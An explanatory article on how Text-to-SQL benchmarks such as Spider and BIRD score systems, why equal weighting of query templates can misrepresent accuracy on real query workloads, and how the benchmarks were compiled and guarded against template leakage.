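# Why Text-to-SQL benchmarks may misrepresent real query workloads: curation, repeated templates and frequency

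## Text-to-SQL tests, query logs and query templates

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. These databases keep data in tables, and to get a figure, a person has to know which tables hold it, how those tables link, and how to write the request in SQL. Most people who need such figures at work can't write the query, so they ask an analyst or wait for somebody to build a report. A Text-to-SQL system lets them type the question themselves, and current systems use a large language model to translate it into SQL.

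Researchers compare text-to-SQL systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. The two best known are Spider and BIRD. Their creators chose questions for variety and did not record how often people ask each kind. In a working database, some questions come up every morning and others once a year, but a benchmark score counts them equally.

### From a question to a result

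A wholesaler's database might have two tables. The `customers` table has a row for each customer, with an id, a name and a region. The `orders` table has a row for each order, with the customer's id, the month and the amount. The tables, their columns and the link between them make up the schema. A sales manager types, "How much did customers in the North spend in March 2026?"

Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, break what happens next into three steps. Software builds a prompt from the question and the schema, written out as text. If the schema is too long for the prompt, the software has to pick out the relevant tables, and it may also add a few solved examples (this is in-context learning). The model then writes its reply, one fragment of text at a time. Finally the software extracts the SQL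 from the reply and runs it. A good reply to the manager would contain this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.region = 'North' AND o.order_month = '2026-03';
```

The `JOIN` line attaches each order to its customer, the `WHERE` line keeps only March orders from northern customers, and `SUM` adds up their amounts. The database returns one row with one number, such as 48,200.

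The model couldn't tell from the schema that the wholesaler writes the region as "North" and not "N". Renggli and colleagues describe a one-letter column for whether a person is active, whose codes even a human expert couldn't guess without looking at the data. BIRD avoids this problem by supplying expert-written hints. Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) point out in *LuthorSQL* that real users don't supply them.

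### Execution accuracy

To make a test item out of the manager's question, an annotator writes the correct SQL in advance. This is the gold query. A scoring program runs the gold query and the model's query on the same database and compares what comes back. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the two results agree. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, the paper that introduced BIRD, define it as

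$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $V_n$ is the result of the gold query for question $n$, and $\hat{V}_n$ is the result of the model's query. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't. So every question contributes at most $1/N$ to the score, whether a thousand people ask it or nobody does.

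*ReToolSQL* (2026) reports that BIRD's scorer turns the results of the model's query and the reference query into unordered sets of rows, and passes the model's query only if the sets are identical. If the model answers the manager with a nested query instead of a join, the SQL looks different but still returns 48,200, so it passes. If the model leaves out the region filter, the query returns sales for the whole country and fails. If the query returns the right total with "North" in a second column, it also fails, although the manager would have been happy with it.

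The method can also pass a wrong query. If only northern customers ordered in March, the query without a region filter also returns 48,200. *Putting Task Expertise into RL...*, an August 2026 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a real example in which a question asks for a customer's average spending per order, but the model averages the prices of individual items. The two averages agree because each of that customer's orders contains a single item. In a pilot training run, 32.8% of the queries that earned credit for a matching result were not fully equivalent to the gold query. That figure comes from a model in training, so it doesn't transfer directly to leaderboard entries.

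Scorers also wrongly reject queries, mostly because a question with several reasonable answers has only one gold query. Renggli and colleagues note that "List the names of all the people" could mean first names only, first and last names in two columns, or both in one column. The gold query matches one of these readings, and the scorer rejects the others.

Execution accuracy remains in use despite its flaws mainly because exact match, the obvious alternative, is worse. Exact match compares the SQL itself after standardizing the format, and it penalizes a correct query that is written in an unexpected way. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that scores 44.67% by exact match and 82.24% by execution on the same Spider questions. In November 2020, the Spider project moved to test suite accuracy, a stricter variant of execution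 accuracy that runs both queries on several versions of the database with different contents. Papers also differ in how they treat column order, row order and empty results, so a gap of about a point between two papers may mean very little. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix this inconsistency.

### Spider and BIRD

Spider came out of Yale in 2018. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, describe 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct SQL queries on 200 databases, covering 138 subject areas from flights to television. Eleven students wrote and checked all of it. The test portion has 2,147 questions on 40 databases, none of which appear in the training portion. In 2018 the best model managed 12.4%, by exact match. Scores by execution now sit around 90%: *MCI-SQL* (2026) reached 88.7% on the test set, and *Agentic Jackal* (2026) puts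 the top at over 90%. (Spider 2.0, released in 2024, is a separate and much harder benchmark built around company data systems, despite the name.)

BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 question-and-query pairs on 95 databases. The databases total 33.4 gigabytes and are bigger and messier than Spider's, and many questions need outside knowledge. Developers can test their systems on a public development set of 1,534 questions. To get an official rank, they send their system to the BIRD team, who run it on a hidden test set of 1,789 questions.

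GPT-4 scored 54.89% on that hidden set in 2023, while a group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. The best entry's score was 71.83% in July 2024, according to BIRD's project page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, and 82% by August 2026, according to Thinking Machines. Many of the high scorers call a model repeatedly and choose among its answers, but single models have nearly caught up. Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

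Thinking Machines describes a model, ReViSQL-K2.6, that scores higher. It reaches 92.97%, slightly above the human score, by taking the majority answer from 16 attempts. But the two scores are not for the same questions, because the model's comes from a corrected version of a small BIRD subset and the human score comes from the original hidden test.

Both benchmarks serve as leaderboards. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one to three points separate the top systems on BIRD, so anything that moves a system's score by two or three points could change the order at the top.

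### Workloads, logs and templates

A workload is every request a database or an assistant receives over some period, including repeats. If forty people at the wholesaler ask for northern sales in March, the workload contains that request forty times. A query log records a workload, with a line for each query that usually gives the time, the user and how long the query took. A database's log contains SQL from every source, including dashboards that refresh on a timer. An assistant's log contains questions in ordinary language and the SQL the assistant produced for each, so the two logs can show different workloads for the same office.

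To count repetition in a log, somebody has to decide when two queries are the same. The most useful unit is the template. Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, define it as the SQL with only its constants masked. The manager's query becomes:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.region = [string] AND o.order_month = [string];
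```

A SQL template can leave the region and month open, so that any region and any month will fit. A question is matched if its correct SQL fits a template the system has already stored from earlier questions.

"Repeated query" can mean at least four things, and readers can infer little about the others from a percentage for one. The examples below illustrate each meaning, starting from the manager's question.

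| Kind of repetition | The later request | Its correct SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | The manager's question again, next morning | Identical, constants included |
| Same template, other constants | "How much did customers in the South spend in April 2026?" | Same tables, columns and join; new region and month |
| Same question in other words | "What were our March 2026 sales to northern customers?" | Identical, constants included |
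| Same SQL shape on other tables | At a hospital: "How many hours did nurses on Ward 4 work in March 2026?" | Also a sum over one join with two filters, but with different tables and columns |

When a question is repeated exactly, the system could reuse the old SQL, but it can't always reuse the old answer because the data may have changed. For example, if a clerk adds a March order after the query first runs, the same query will return a different total for March.

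If only the constants differ, the system has less to do, but it must still recognize the template and fill in "South" and "2026-04" correctly.

When a user rewords a question, the database receives the same SQL as before and logs an exact repeat, but the language model receives a sentence that may be new to it. Models are sensitive to such changes in wording. *SPENCE* (2026) tested models on rephrased Spider questions, and every model's accuracy fell by more than 10 to 15 points on the paraphrases furthest from the original sentence structure. *SPENCE* attributes the drop to models having seen Spider, or something very close to it, in training.

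The same question can also produce different SQL queries. "How many orders shipped last month?" is worded the same in April and May, but if the system writes the month into the SQL as a constant, the two queries differ.

The hospital question has the same structure as the manager's. Some researchers define templates more loosely, blanking out table and column names, and would count the two as one template. This definition is reasonable for studying which SQL constructions people use, but it also makes a log look more repetitive. The extra repetition has limited practical use because a template for `orders` and `customers` can't answer questions about nurses. Jivani and colleagues therefore keep a separate store of templates for each database.

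### The complaint about frequency

Jivani and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay write that Spider and BIRD are "curated without any regard to preserve the actual frequency" of repeated queries. Their point is that the number of times a query appears in the collection doesn't show how often people need it. The wholesaler's staff might use the regional sales template three hundred times a month, but only once look up customers who have never ordered. A collection made for variety could include one question of each type, and the two would count equally. Jivani and colleagues aren't saying that the questions are unrealistic or that the gold queries are wrong. They also aren't saying that the benchmarks contain no repeats, since Spider has nearly twice as many questions as distinct queries.

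They were building TeCoD, a system that reuses stored templates, and needed repeated queries to test it. The remark appears in their description of the test data, where they present the problem as an obstacle to work around. It identifies something missing from the benchmarks but does not establish how much this affects scores. The belief behind it is fairly common. Memon and colleagues open with the premise, given without figures, that most questions put to an organization's data are routine.

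Yu and colleagues, by contrast, treated repetition as a problem. In older datasets the same SQL appeared in both training and test questions, so a model could memorize a set of templates and merely choose among them. They called the resulting accuracy "artificially inflated" and tested Spider models on unfamiliar databases to prevent it. This was the right choice for measuring whether a model can handle a database it has never seen, but an assistant that has served the same wholesaler for three years can legitimately reuse last month's query.

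The omission could change measured accuracy in two ways. First, it affects how much each template counts towards the score. If a system handles common templates well and rare ones badly, its users will see higher accuracy than the leaderboard reports, or lower accuracy if the pattern is reversed. Second, a system that stores checked questions and queries may do better on a question that matches a stored one than on a new one, and a test on unfamiliar databases doesn't measure this advantage.

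Benchmarks also provide little information about response time, the wait between typing a question and seeing the result. BIRD's speed measure, the Valid Efficiency Score, compares the running time of the model's SQL with that of the gold query but leaves out the time the model spends writing the SQL. Su and colleagues tried to collect time and cost figures for published systems and found that few papers report them precisely enough to use. The wait depends heavily on the system's design. The small model in *LuthorSQL* takes 0.84 seconds per question on a single graphics processor, while an agent that explores the database before answering needs several rounds of model calls and queries. A system that recognizes a matched question could skip much of that work, but a test made up of unfamiliar questions would not measure the time saved.

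## How query frequency changes an accuracy score

Suppose people ask a Text-to-SQL system questions from $K$ templates. Template $t$ accounts for a share $p_t$ of the questions, so the shares add up to 1, and the system gets a fraction $a_t$ of that template's questions right. A test with equally many questions from every template gives the plain mean of the accuracies:

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} a_t$$

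The system's users get a different figure. If half of their questions come from one template, accuracy on that template makes up half of what they experience. Their figure is the frequency-weighted accuracy:

$$A_p = \sum_{t=1}^{K} p_t\, a_t$$

Engineers have for decades assessed ordinary software by weighting failures by how often users trigger them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the probability of failure as a sum over everything users might ask of a system, with each demand weighted by its frequency. Frequency-weighted accuracy is 1 minus that probability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many failures as fixing a hundred of those rare faults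 (0.2 a year compared with 0.02).

Zhao also distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use, and places benchmarks of hard, curated tasks closer to fault-finding. Equal weights suit that purpose, since a rare weakness is still worth finding. They become a problem when someone reads the score as the accuracy to expect in practice.

### The covariance formula

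The average share is $1/K$, because $K$ shares add up to 1. The covariance of share and accuracy measures whether templates with above-average shares also tend to have above-average accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(p_t - \frac{1}{K}\right)\left(a_t - \bar{a}\right)$$

Multiplying out the brackets turns the sum into $A_p - \bar{a} - \bar{a} + \bar{a}$, which is just $A_p - \bar{a}$. So

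$$A_p - \bar{a} = K\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,a)$$

Economists call this identity the Olley–Pakes decomposition and use it to see whether an industry's more productive firms are also its larger ones. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, applies it with market shares in place of $p$ and productivity in place of $a$.

If share and accuracy are uncorrelated, the right-hand side is zero and the plain mean equals the accuracy users get. Leaving out frequencies then introduces no error, however repetitive the workload is. Repeated queries alone therefore don't prove that a benchmark score is off; the system must also do better or worse on the questions that repeat.

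Weighting questions by how often users ask them could raise or lower the accuracy score. Common questions may be simple, such as a request for a monthly total, in which case a benchmark would understate the accuracy users see. But common questions may also contain the most company shorthand, such as "active customers" or "net sales", and a model that doesn't know the shorthand would fail on them.

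Another way to write the formula gives a limit on the size of the effect:

$$A_p - \bar{a} = r \cdot c \cdot s$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between share and accuracy, $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, and $c$ is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their average. A correlation is always between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed $c \cdot s$ in either direction. If a system is about equally accurate on every template, $s$ is small and the weights hardly change the score.

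Results on reading comprehension show how much $s$ can differ between models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2% on high-school reading questions. If yes/no questions make up 90% of use, its weighted average is 87.3%. If they make up 10%, it is 58.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same two sets, so the same change in use lowers its average only from 89.4% to 84.6%. The researchers chose the weights to test sensitivity, so these averages don't describe actual use.

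### A ranking that reverses

In this invented example, the wholesaler's staff ask questions from five templates, and the company is choosing between systems A and B. The last column gives A's scores in reverse order, so that A is best at the rarest template.

| Template | Share of questions | System A | System B | A reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in one region in one month | 50% | 95% | 70% | 40% |
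| One customer's spending in a month | 20% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Number of orders above some amount | 15% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Biggest customers of the year | 10% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Customers whose spending halved in a year | 5% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| **Plain mean** | | **65%** | **70%** | **65%** |
| **Frequency-weighted accuracy** | | **79.5%** | **70%** | **51.75%** |

B beats A by 5 points on a leaderboard that counts every template equally, but A beats B by 9.5 points when templates are weighted by how often the office staff use them. The covariance between A's accuracy and the template weights is 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying that by the number of templates, five, gives the 14.5 points by which A's weighted accuracy exceeds its plain mean. B's accuracy is the same on every template, so weighting doesn't change its score. If A's scores were reversed across the templates, its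 plain mean would still be 65%, but the staff would get a wrong answer almost half the time.

The reversal would occur even if the regional sales template made up well under 50% of questions. A and B would tie at a share of about 19%, if the other four templates kept their proportions to one another. The same calculation works with measured accuracies.

For a ranking, the covariance that matters is the one between frequency and A's lead over B:

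$$A_p^{A} - A_p^{B} = \left(\bar{a}^{A} - \bar{a}^{B}\right) + K\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(p,\; a^{A} - a^{B}\right)$$

If two systems are more accurate on common questions by the same amount, weighting by frequency raises both scores and leaves their order unchanged. The top systems on BIRD have such close scores that a small covariance between question frequency and the difference in their accuracy could reorder them. But systems built on similar models probably fail on similar questions, which would keep that covariance small.

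Frequency and accuracy can also covary by chance, even if common questions are generally no easier than rare ones. If A's five scores are shuffled at random among the five templates, the weighted accuracy averages 65% over all possible orders, the same as the plain mean, but its standard deviation is about 8 points. A system's accuracy at a company with a few dominant templates can therefore be well above or below its benchmark score just because of how it happens to do on those few. With hundreds of templates of similar frequency, these chance differences would mostly cancel out.

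### Accuracy that rises with use

So far each template has had a fixed accuracy, but that assumption fails for a system that reuses stored questions and queries.

In *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025) split the questions for each database in BIRD's development set in half. On one half, an agent received feedback from a simulated expert until its SQL was right or it ran out of attempts, and it stored what it had learned. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 32.9% before the feedback to 81.7% when the researchers asked them again without feedback. On the other half, which the agent had never practised, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 51.3%. The simulated expert was a language model that could see the gold query, so a busy colleague would probably give poorer feedback. With feedback, the agent had reached 91.3% on the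 repeated questions, about ten points higher than it later scored from memory.

In the experiments by Jivani and colleagues, putting three solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by almost 20 points on matched questions and by about 2 on unmatched ones. Their system, TeCoD, forces the model to follow the matching template, which raised accuracy on matched BIRD questions from about 60% to almost 90%. It lowered accuracy on unmatched questions by 3 to 7 points because it sometimes applied a template that didn't fit.

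To see what this does to a workload, take an invented system C that gets 60% of questions right when it has no example of the template and 90% when it has one. It stores a correct example after the first question from each template. If questions arrive independently, the chance that template $t$ has come up at least once in $n$ earlier questions is

$$1 - (1 - p_t)^n$$

With the wholesaler's shares, this chance after ten questions is 99.9% for regional sales and 40% for customers whose spending halved. C's expected accuracy on the eleventh question is 86.5%.

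A benchmark run without history would give C 60% on every template. Its covariance would be zero and any weighting would give 60%, so reweighting can't recover the missing 26.5 points. About 22.5 of those points come from having any history, and even an unweighted mean would include them if the test supplied the history. The other 4 arise because the most common templates are the most likely to be stored already.

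This calculation assumes that someone checks the stored SQL. If nobody does, a wrong query for regional sales could return wrong answers for half the workload, and frequent use would lower the system's accuracy instead of raising it.

A test of such a system has to present questions in sequence and let the system keep what it learns. *StreamBench* (2024) does this for language-model agents in general. Methods that learned during the test did better overall than methods that didn't, although the gain varied between datasets. Simply telling the agent whether each answer was correct helped.

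### Limits of reweighting

The easiest remedy for missing frequencies is to keep the existing test and recompute the score using each template's share of the queries in a log. This works only for templates that the test contains. If the test lacks the wholesaler's rarest template, A's weighted accuracy could be anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5%, depending on how A does on the missing 5% of questions. If it lacks regional sales, the range is 32% to 82%, which is too wide to be useful. The US National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) states the general principle that testers must first characterize the population they want to study, including its infrequent and exceptional members.

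This is a severe problem in Text-to-SQL because templates for the wholesaler's private tables won't appear in Spider or BIRD. Anyone reweighting those benchmarks has to use broader groups. *A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (2026), for example, matches categories of SQL structure to their frequencies in a query log. Anyone using such groups has to assume that a model's accuracy on one kind of query about flights carries over to the same kind of query about wholesale orders.

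Unequal weights usually also make a score less precise, because a few templates now decide most of it. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish. If the weights $w_t$ add up to 1, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

The effective number of templates is 5 with equal weights and $1/0.325$, or about 3.1, with the wholesaler's shares. If the test has 100 questions per template, the weighted score is about as precise as a plain mean over 308 questions rather than all 500. For system B, the standard error grows from 2.0 to 2.6 points, which can easily hide a difference between two neighbouring systems on a leaderboard.

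*balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for correcting biased samples, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails whenever frequency changes a score, because the score changes only when shares and accuracy are related. With 100 questions per template, weighting lowers A's standard error from 1.9 points to 1.6, because half the weight goes to a template that A nearly always gets right. If A's scores are reversed, weighting raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.8. Kish's figure of 3.1 out of 5 is therefore a reasonable warning, but calculating the standard error requires each template's results.

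Adding copies of common questions to the test doesn't restore the precision, because repeated attempts at one question aren't independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites work by Miller in which accounting for repeated sampling of the same items more than tripled standard errors in some cases.

It is better to write new questions in proportion to use. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, describes how testers distributed 500 test cases across the operations of a call-forwarding service. They gave 85 of the cases, or 17%, to processing fax calls, in line with that operation's expected share of use. They then varied the details within each operation, so the 85 cases weren't copies.

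Even accurate shares can go out of date when the system changes, because people adapt their questions to what they think it can do. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example about drafting emails. An old model and a new one both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but for difficult requests the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and a user who gets an excellent draft tries something difficult next. Over two rounds, the new model succeeds 81.1% of the time and the old one 86.65%, although the new one is at least as good at both kinds of request.

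The wholesaler's log has the same weakness, since it contains only the questions staff thought were worth asking the old assistant. If that assistant always got refunds wrong, staff may have stopped asking about them, and refund questions would have almost no weight in the log. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the accuracy on each type as well as the overall success rate.

### Frequency and importance

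A rare question can matter more than a common one. Only one in twenty of the wholesaler's questions is about customers whose spending has halved, but management may use the answer to decide which contracts to renegotiate. A manager who looks at the regional sales figure every day may well notice if it is wrong one morning. Nobody knows roughly what the list of customers who have cut their spending should look like, so a mistake in it could affect a decision without anyone noticing.

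The formula can take this into account. Let $v_t$ be the cost of a wrong answer on template $t$. Each template's weight is then its share of the total cost at stake:

$$w_t = \frac{p_t\, v_t}{\sum_{s} p_s\, v_s} \qquad\qquad A_w = \sum_{t} w_t\, a_t$$

The covariance formula still holds, with $w$ in place of $p$. If an error on the template about shrinking customers matters 20 times as much as any other error, that template's weight rises from 5% to 51%. A's score then drops from 79.5% to 60.3%, below B's, which stays at 70%. The two systems tie when an error on that template matters about 7.3 times as much as any other.

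The objection is sound, and a company that chose A on frequency alone could be making an expensive mistake. But the objection doesn't justify equal weights. The weights would be equal only if the cost of an error were inversely proportional to the template's frequency, so that an error on the 5% template cost ten times as much as one on the 50% template. Nothing makes real costs follow that pattern, and a benchmark's creators can't know a particular company's costs or its query frequencies.

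Reliability engineers adjust for importance too. Musa's testers based each operation's frequency mainly on use, then modified it for critical operations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its frequent failures are harmless and its rare ones catastrophic. A single average can hide this, even when failures are weighted by severity, because many small successes can offset one disaster. Zhao's hypothetical standard for a customer-support assistant therefore applies only to serious failures. The company accepts the assistant if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in one.

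Checking a rare template to that standard takes more questions than it would get in a test divided by frequency. In such a test of 500 questions, the template about shrinking customers gets 25, and if A answers 40% of them correctly, the standard error is nearly 10 percentage points. Zhao describes a solution called importance sampling, in which testers ask such questions more often than users do and then reweight the results to match the real frequencies. The costs $v_t$ are harder to obtain, because a query log contains the information needed to calculate $p_t$ but usually nothing about $v_t$. The company therefore has to ask the people who act on the answers, then check whether it would choose the same system under other plausible estimates.

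## How Spider and BIRD were compiled and how often their queries repeat

Spider and BIRD both contain repeated queries, which are easier to count than to interpret. A template may appear twice because people often need it, or because the benchmark's writers had instructions to word their questions two ways. Telling these apart requires looking at how the writers worked.

### Spider: students with a checklist

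Yu and colleagues had to find databases before anyone could write Spider's questions, and organizations seldom publish theirs. About 70 of the 200 databases come from college courses, SQL tutorials, textbooks and files on the web. For another 40 or so, the team took empty schemas from a website of samples, filled them with machine-generated rows and corrected the important fields by hand. They built the remaining 90 from Wikipedia tables in WikiSQL, an earlier benchmark. Hardly any of these databases are likely to have been used in a working office, so there was probably no query log to draw questions from.

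Eight computer science students then wrote 20 to 50 questions for each database, along with the SQL to answer them. Yu and colleagues required the queries for each database to cover joins, filters, sorting, grouping, nested queries and set operations such as `EXCEPT`, and to use every table at least once. After writing one question about the wholesaler's regional sales, a student would have covered a join and a sum. They would then have looked for a question that needed `EXCEPT`, because asking about another region's sales would not have met any new requirement.

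The students had to avoid vague questions such as "What is the most popular class at University X?", where "popular" could refer to ratings or to enrollment. They also avoided questions that needed outside knowledge, even knowing that the person an employee "reports to" is the employee's manager. Yu and colleagues accept that people ask real systems ambiguous questions, but leave those for later research.

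A different student checked each question and confirmed that the queries for the database covered the checklist. Native English speakers then corrected the wording and added paraphrases of some questions for variety. The most experienced annotator made the final decisions, and a script ran every query to make sure it worked. The whole job took about 1,000 hours.

Yu and colleagues wanted questions "reflective of how humans actually use databases", so they didn't generate any by script. Handwritten questions probably sound more natural, but the checklist largely determined how many of each kind went in. The instructions called for nested queries in every database, whether or not its users would have needed them. Spider has 844 nested queries, compared with 523 in the paper's nine older datasets combined.

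### BIRD: separate teams for questions and SQL

Li and colleagues built BIRD between September 2022 and March 2023 for $97,654. About half of the databases come from a Czech repository of relational data and about a third from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. For the hidden test, the team designed new databases around real tables, because the public databases might already be in a language model's training data.

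Applicants for the question-writing job received descriptions of three databases and wrote ten questions about each. Three experts voted on every question, and applicants needed at least eight valid questions per database to be hired. Eleven native English speakers passed. They earned 60 cents for each valid question and didn't have to write any SQL.

A second team, made up of data engineers and database students, wrote the SQL for a dollar a query. Two of them worked on each question independently. If their queries returned the same result, the experts chose one of the two. If not, the experts went through the question with them until everyone agreed, but some of the final gold queries were still wrong.

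If the correct SQL for a question returned nothing, the experts also adjusted the question's conditions until it returned something. In an office, an empty result is often useful. For example, a sales manager who asks which northern customers placed an order above some amount may be glad to learn that none did, but BIRD's experts would have changed that question.

Li and colleagues also completed a datasheet, a standard form about where a dataset comes from. They wrote "No" in the field for the sampling strategy, which applies if the data are a sample from a larger set. There was no larger set of questions to sample, because eleven people made up the questions after reading the database descriptions. The paper reports that 30.4% of BIRD's questions involve counting and 20.3% involve ranking, but these percentages describe only what those eleven people wrote.

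The team also chose the mix of easy and hard questions. The SQL annotators rated each question on four scales, and the paper reports a mix of 30% simple, 60% moderate and 10% challenging. Those proportions don't match its scores for the development set. With hints, ChatGPT scored 45.44% on simple questions, 26.14% on moderate ones, 19.01% on challenging ones and 37.22% overall. A 30/60/10 mix would give 31.2% overall. The overall scores with and without hints fit the breakdown only if about 61% of the development questions are simple and 29% moderate. This apparent mix raises ChatGPT's overall score with hints by six points compared with the stated mix, and neither mix is based on records of use.

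### Which came first, the question or the SQL

Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026), in *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, compare how the creators of ten benchmarks obtained their questions. Nine of the benchmarks fall into three groups, and the tenth, AmbiQT, reuses Spider's questions.

| Order of work | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Question first, then SQL | BIRD, KaggleDBQA, CoSQL, SParC |
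| SQL first, then question | WikiSQL, Spider 2.0, BEAVER, Ambrosia |
| Both together | Spider |

Writing a question from an existing SQL query guarantees that the question has a translation, but the question then tends to sound like a description of the query. Dörschner and colleagues see the same problem in Spider, because the students who wrote its questions already had the SQL in mind. BIRD's writers were freer, but they still worked from full descriptions of each database and knew that someone would have to turn their questions into SQL. When Dörschner and colleagues gave 80 students only a rough description of a database and a problem to solve, little more than a third of the resulting questions had a clear SQL translation.

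The order in which questions and SQL queries are written affects the questions' wording more than their frequency. In either order, somebody other than a user usually decides how many of each kind to include. The result can still be heavily skewed. WikiSQL's queries came from software that generated one pattern more than half the time, and crowd workers then put them into fluent English. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) reports that 42,816 of WikiSQL's 80,654 questions share a single SQL pattern when table names, column names and constants are blanked out. The pattern selects one column from a table where another column equals some value.

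Starting from SQL could preserve real query frequencies if the SQL came from a query log and the benchmark's creators kept the repeated queries. But researchers in 2018 had a good reason to remove them.

### Repetition as leakage

Older text-to-SQL datasets usually covered one database each. GeoQuery has questions about US geography, and ATIS has questions from people booking flights. Yu and colleagues note that these datasets had few distinct queries, so their creators enlarged them by collecting about four to ten wordings of each query. Researchers then split the question-and-query pairs at random into training and test sets, so a test question could be a rewording of a training question with the same SQL.

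If the training set contains "What states border Texas?" and the test set contains "Which states are next to Massachusetts?", the model can answer the test question by reusing the SQL from training and changing the state name.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues called this division a question split and proposed adding a query split. They replaced the names and numbers in each SQL query with variables but kept the tables and columns, which gives templates in the strict sense. They then put all the questions for a template into the same set, so no template in the test set appeared in training. The table shows the exact-match scores under each split for one of their models, a neural network that could copy words from the question into the SQL.

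| Dataset | Questions per template | Question split | Query split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 70% | 0% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100% | 4% |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 51% | 32% |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 59% | 5% |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 71% | 20% |
| IMDB | 1.5 | 26% | 9% |
| Yelp | 1.2 | 12% | 4% |
| Academic | 1.1 | 81% | 74% |

On Advising, a dataset of students' questions about university courses, the model's score fell from 70% to 0% under the query split. For 675 of the 705 test questions, it produced SQL that fitted a different template in the dataset. It had learned to choose among the templates it was trained on, which no longer included the correct one.

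Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also built a system that could only pick a template from the training set and fill in the blanks with words from the question. Under the question split, it scored 80% on Advising, 10 points more than the copying model, and 95% on Restaurants. Under the query split, it scored zero on every dataset because none of the test templates appeared in the training set.

The drop is small for Academic partly because the dataset has hardly any repeats, which makes the two splits nearly the same. But removing repeats doesn't make new templates easier. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues kept only one question per template in four of the datasets and reran the query split, accuracy stayed the same or fell.

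These models are much weaker than today's. Systems that score around 90% on Spider are writing SQL for databases that were not in its training set, so they can't be relying on a list of its training templates. This makes the size of the 2018 drop a poor guide to how much a current system would lose. The drop does explain why Spider's designers were so wary of repetition, since a good part of the 70% score on Advising came from recall but looked like progress in understanding questions.

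*Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, a 2022 survey, presents Spider's database split as a further step in the same direction. With this split, the model never sees the test databases during training. This rules out reused templates almost automatically, because a template names particular tables and columns. *Integrity audit*, Ashsinha1's 2026 check of Spider's public data on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, found no database that appears in both the training and development sets. Only 8 of the 1,034 development questions had the same SQL as a training question, and all 8 were simple row counts on tables that happened to have the same name, such as `airlines`.

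### When a repeated query is legitimate

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues write that if a dataset covers everything users might want to know, the question split correctly tests whether a system can cope with different wordings. It can't test whether a system that has learned "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" can combine the two. They recommend reporting both splits.

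Researchers mostly followed the stricter half of that advice. Spider made the database split standard, and *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) lists it alongside the query split as a test of generalization. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023) tested language models on eight of the older datasets, using the query splits so that models couldn't succeed by memorizing SQL.

The complaint about frequency starts from the other half, since an office assistant can legitimately reuse templates it has seen. Let $m$ be the share of questions that match a template the system has seen. Its accuracy is then

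$$A = m\,A_{\text{seen}} + (1-m)\,A_{\text{new}}$$

The GeoQuery results allow a rough estimate of accuracy on familiar and new templates. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues calculated that a perfect template picker would score 78% under the question split, so about 78% of those test questions had a template in the training set. The copying model scored 71% on that split and 20% on the query split. If it also got 20% of the new templates right under the question split, it must have got about 85% of the familiar ones right. At those rates, it would correctly answer about 53% of an office's questions if half of them used familiar templates.

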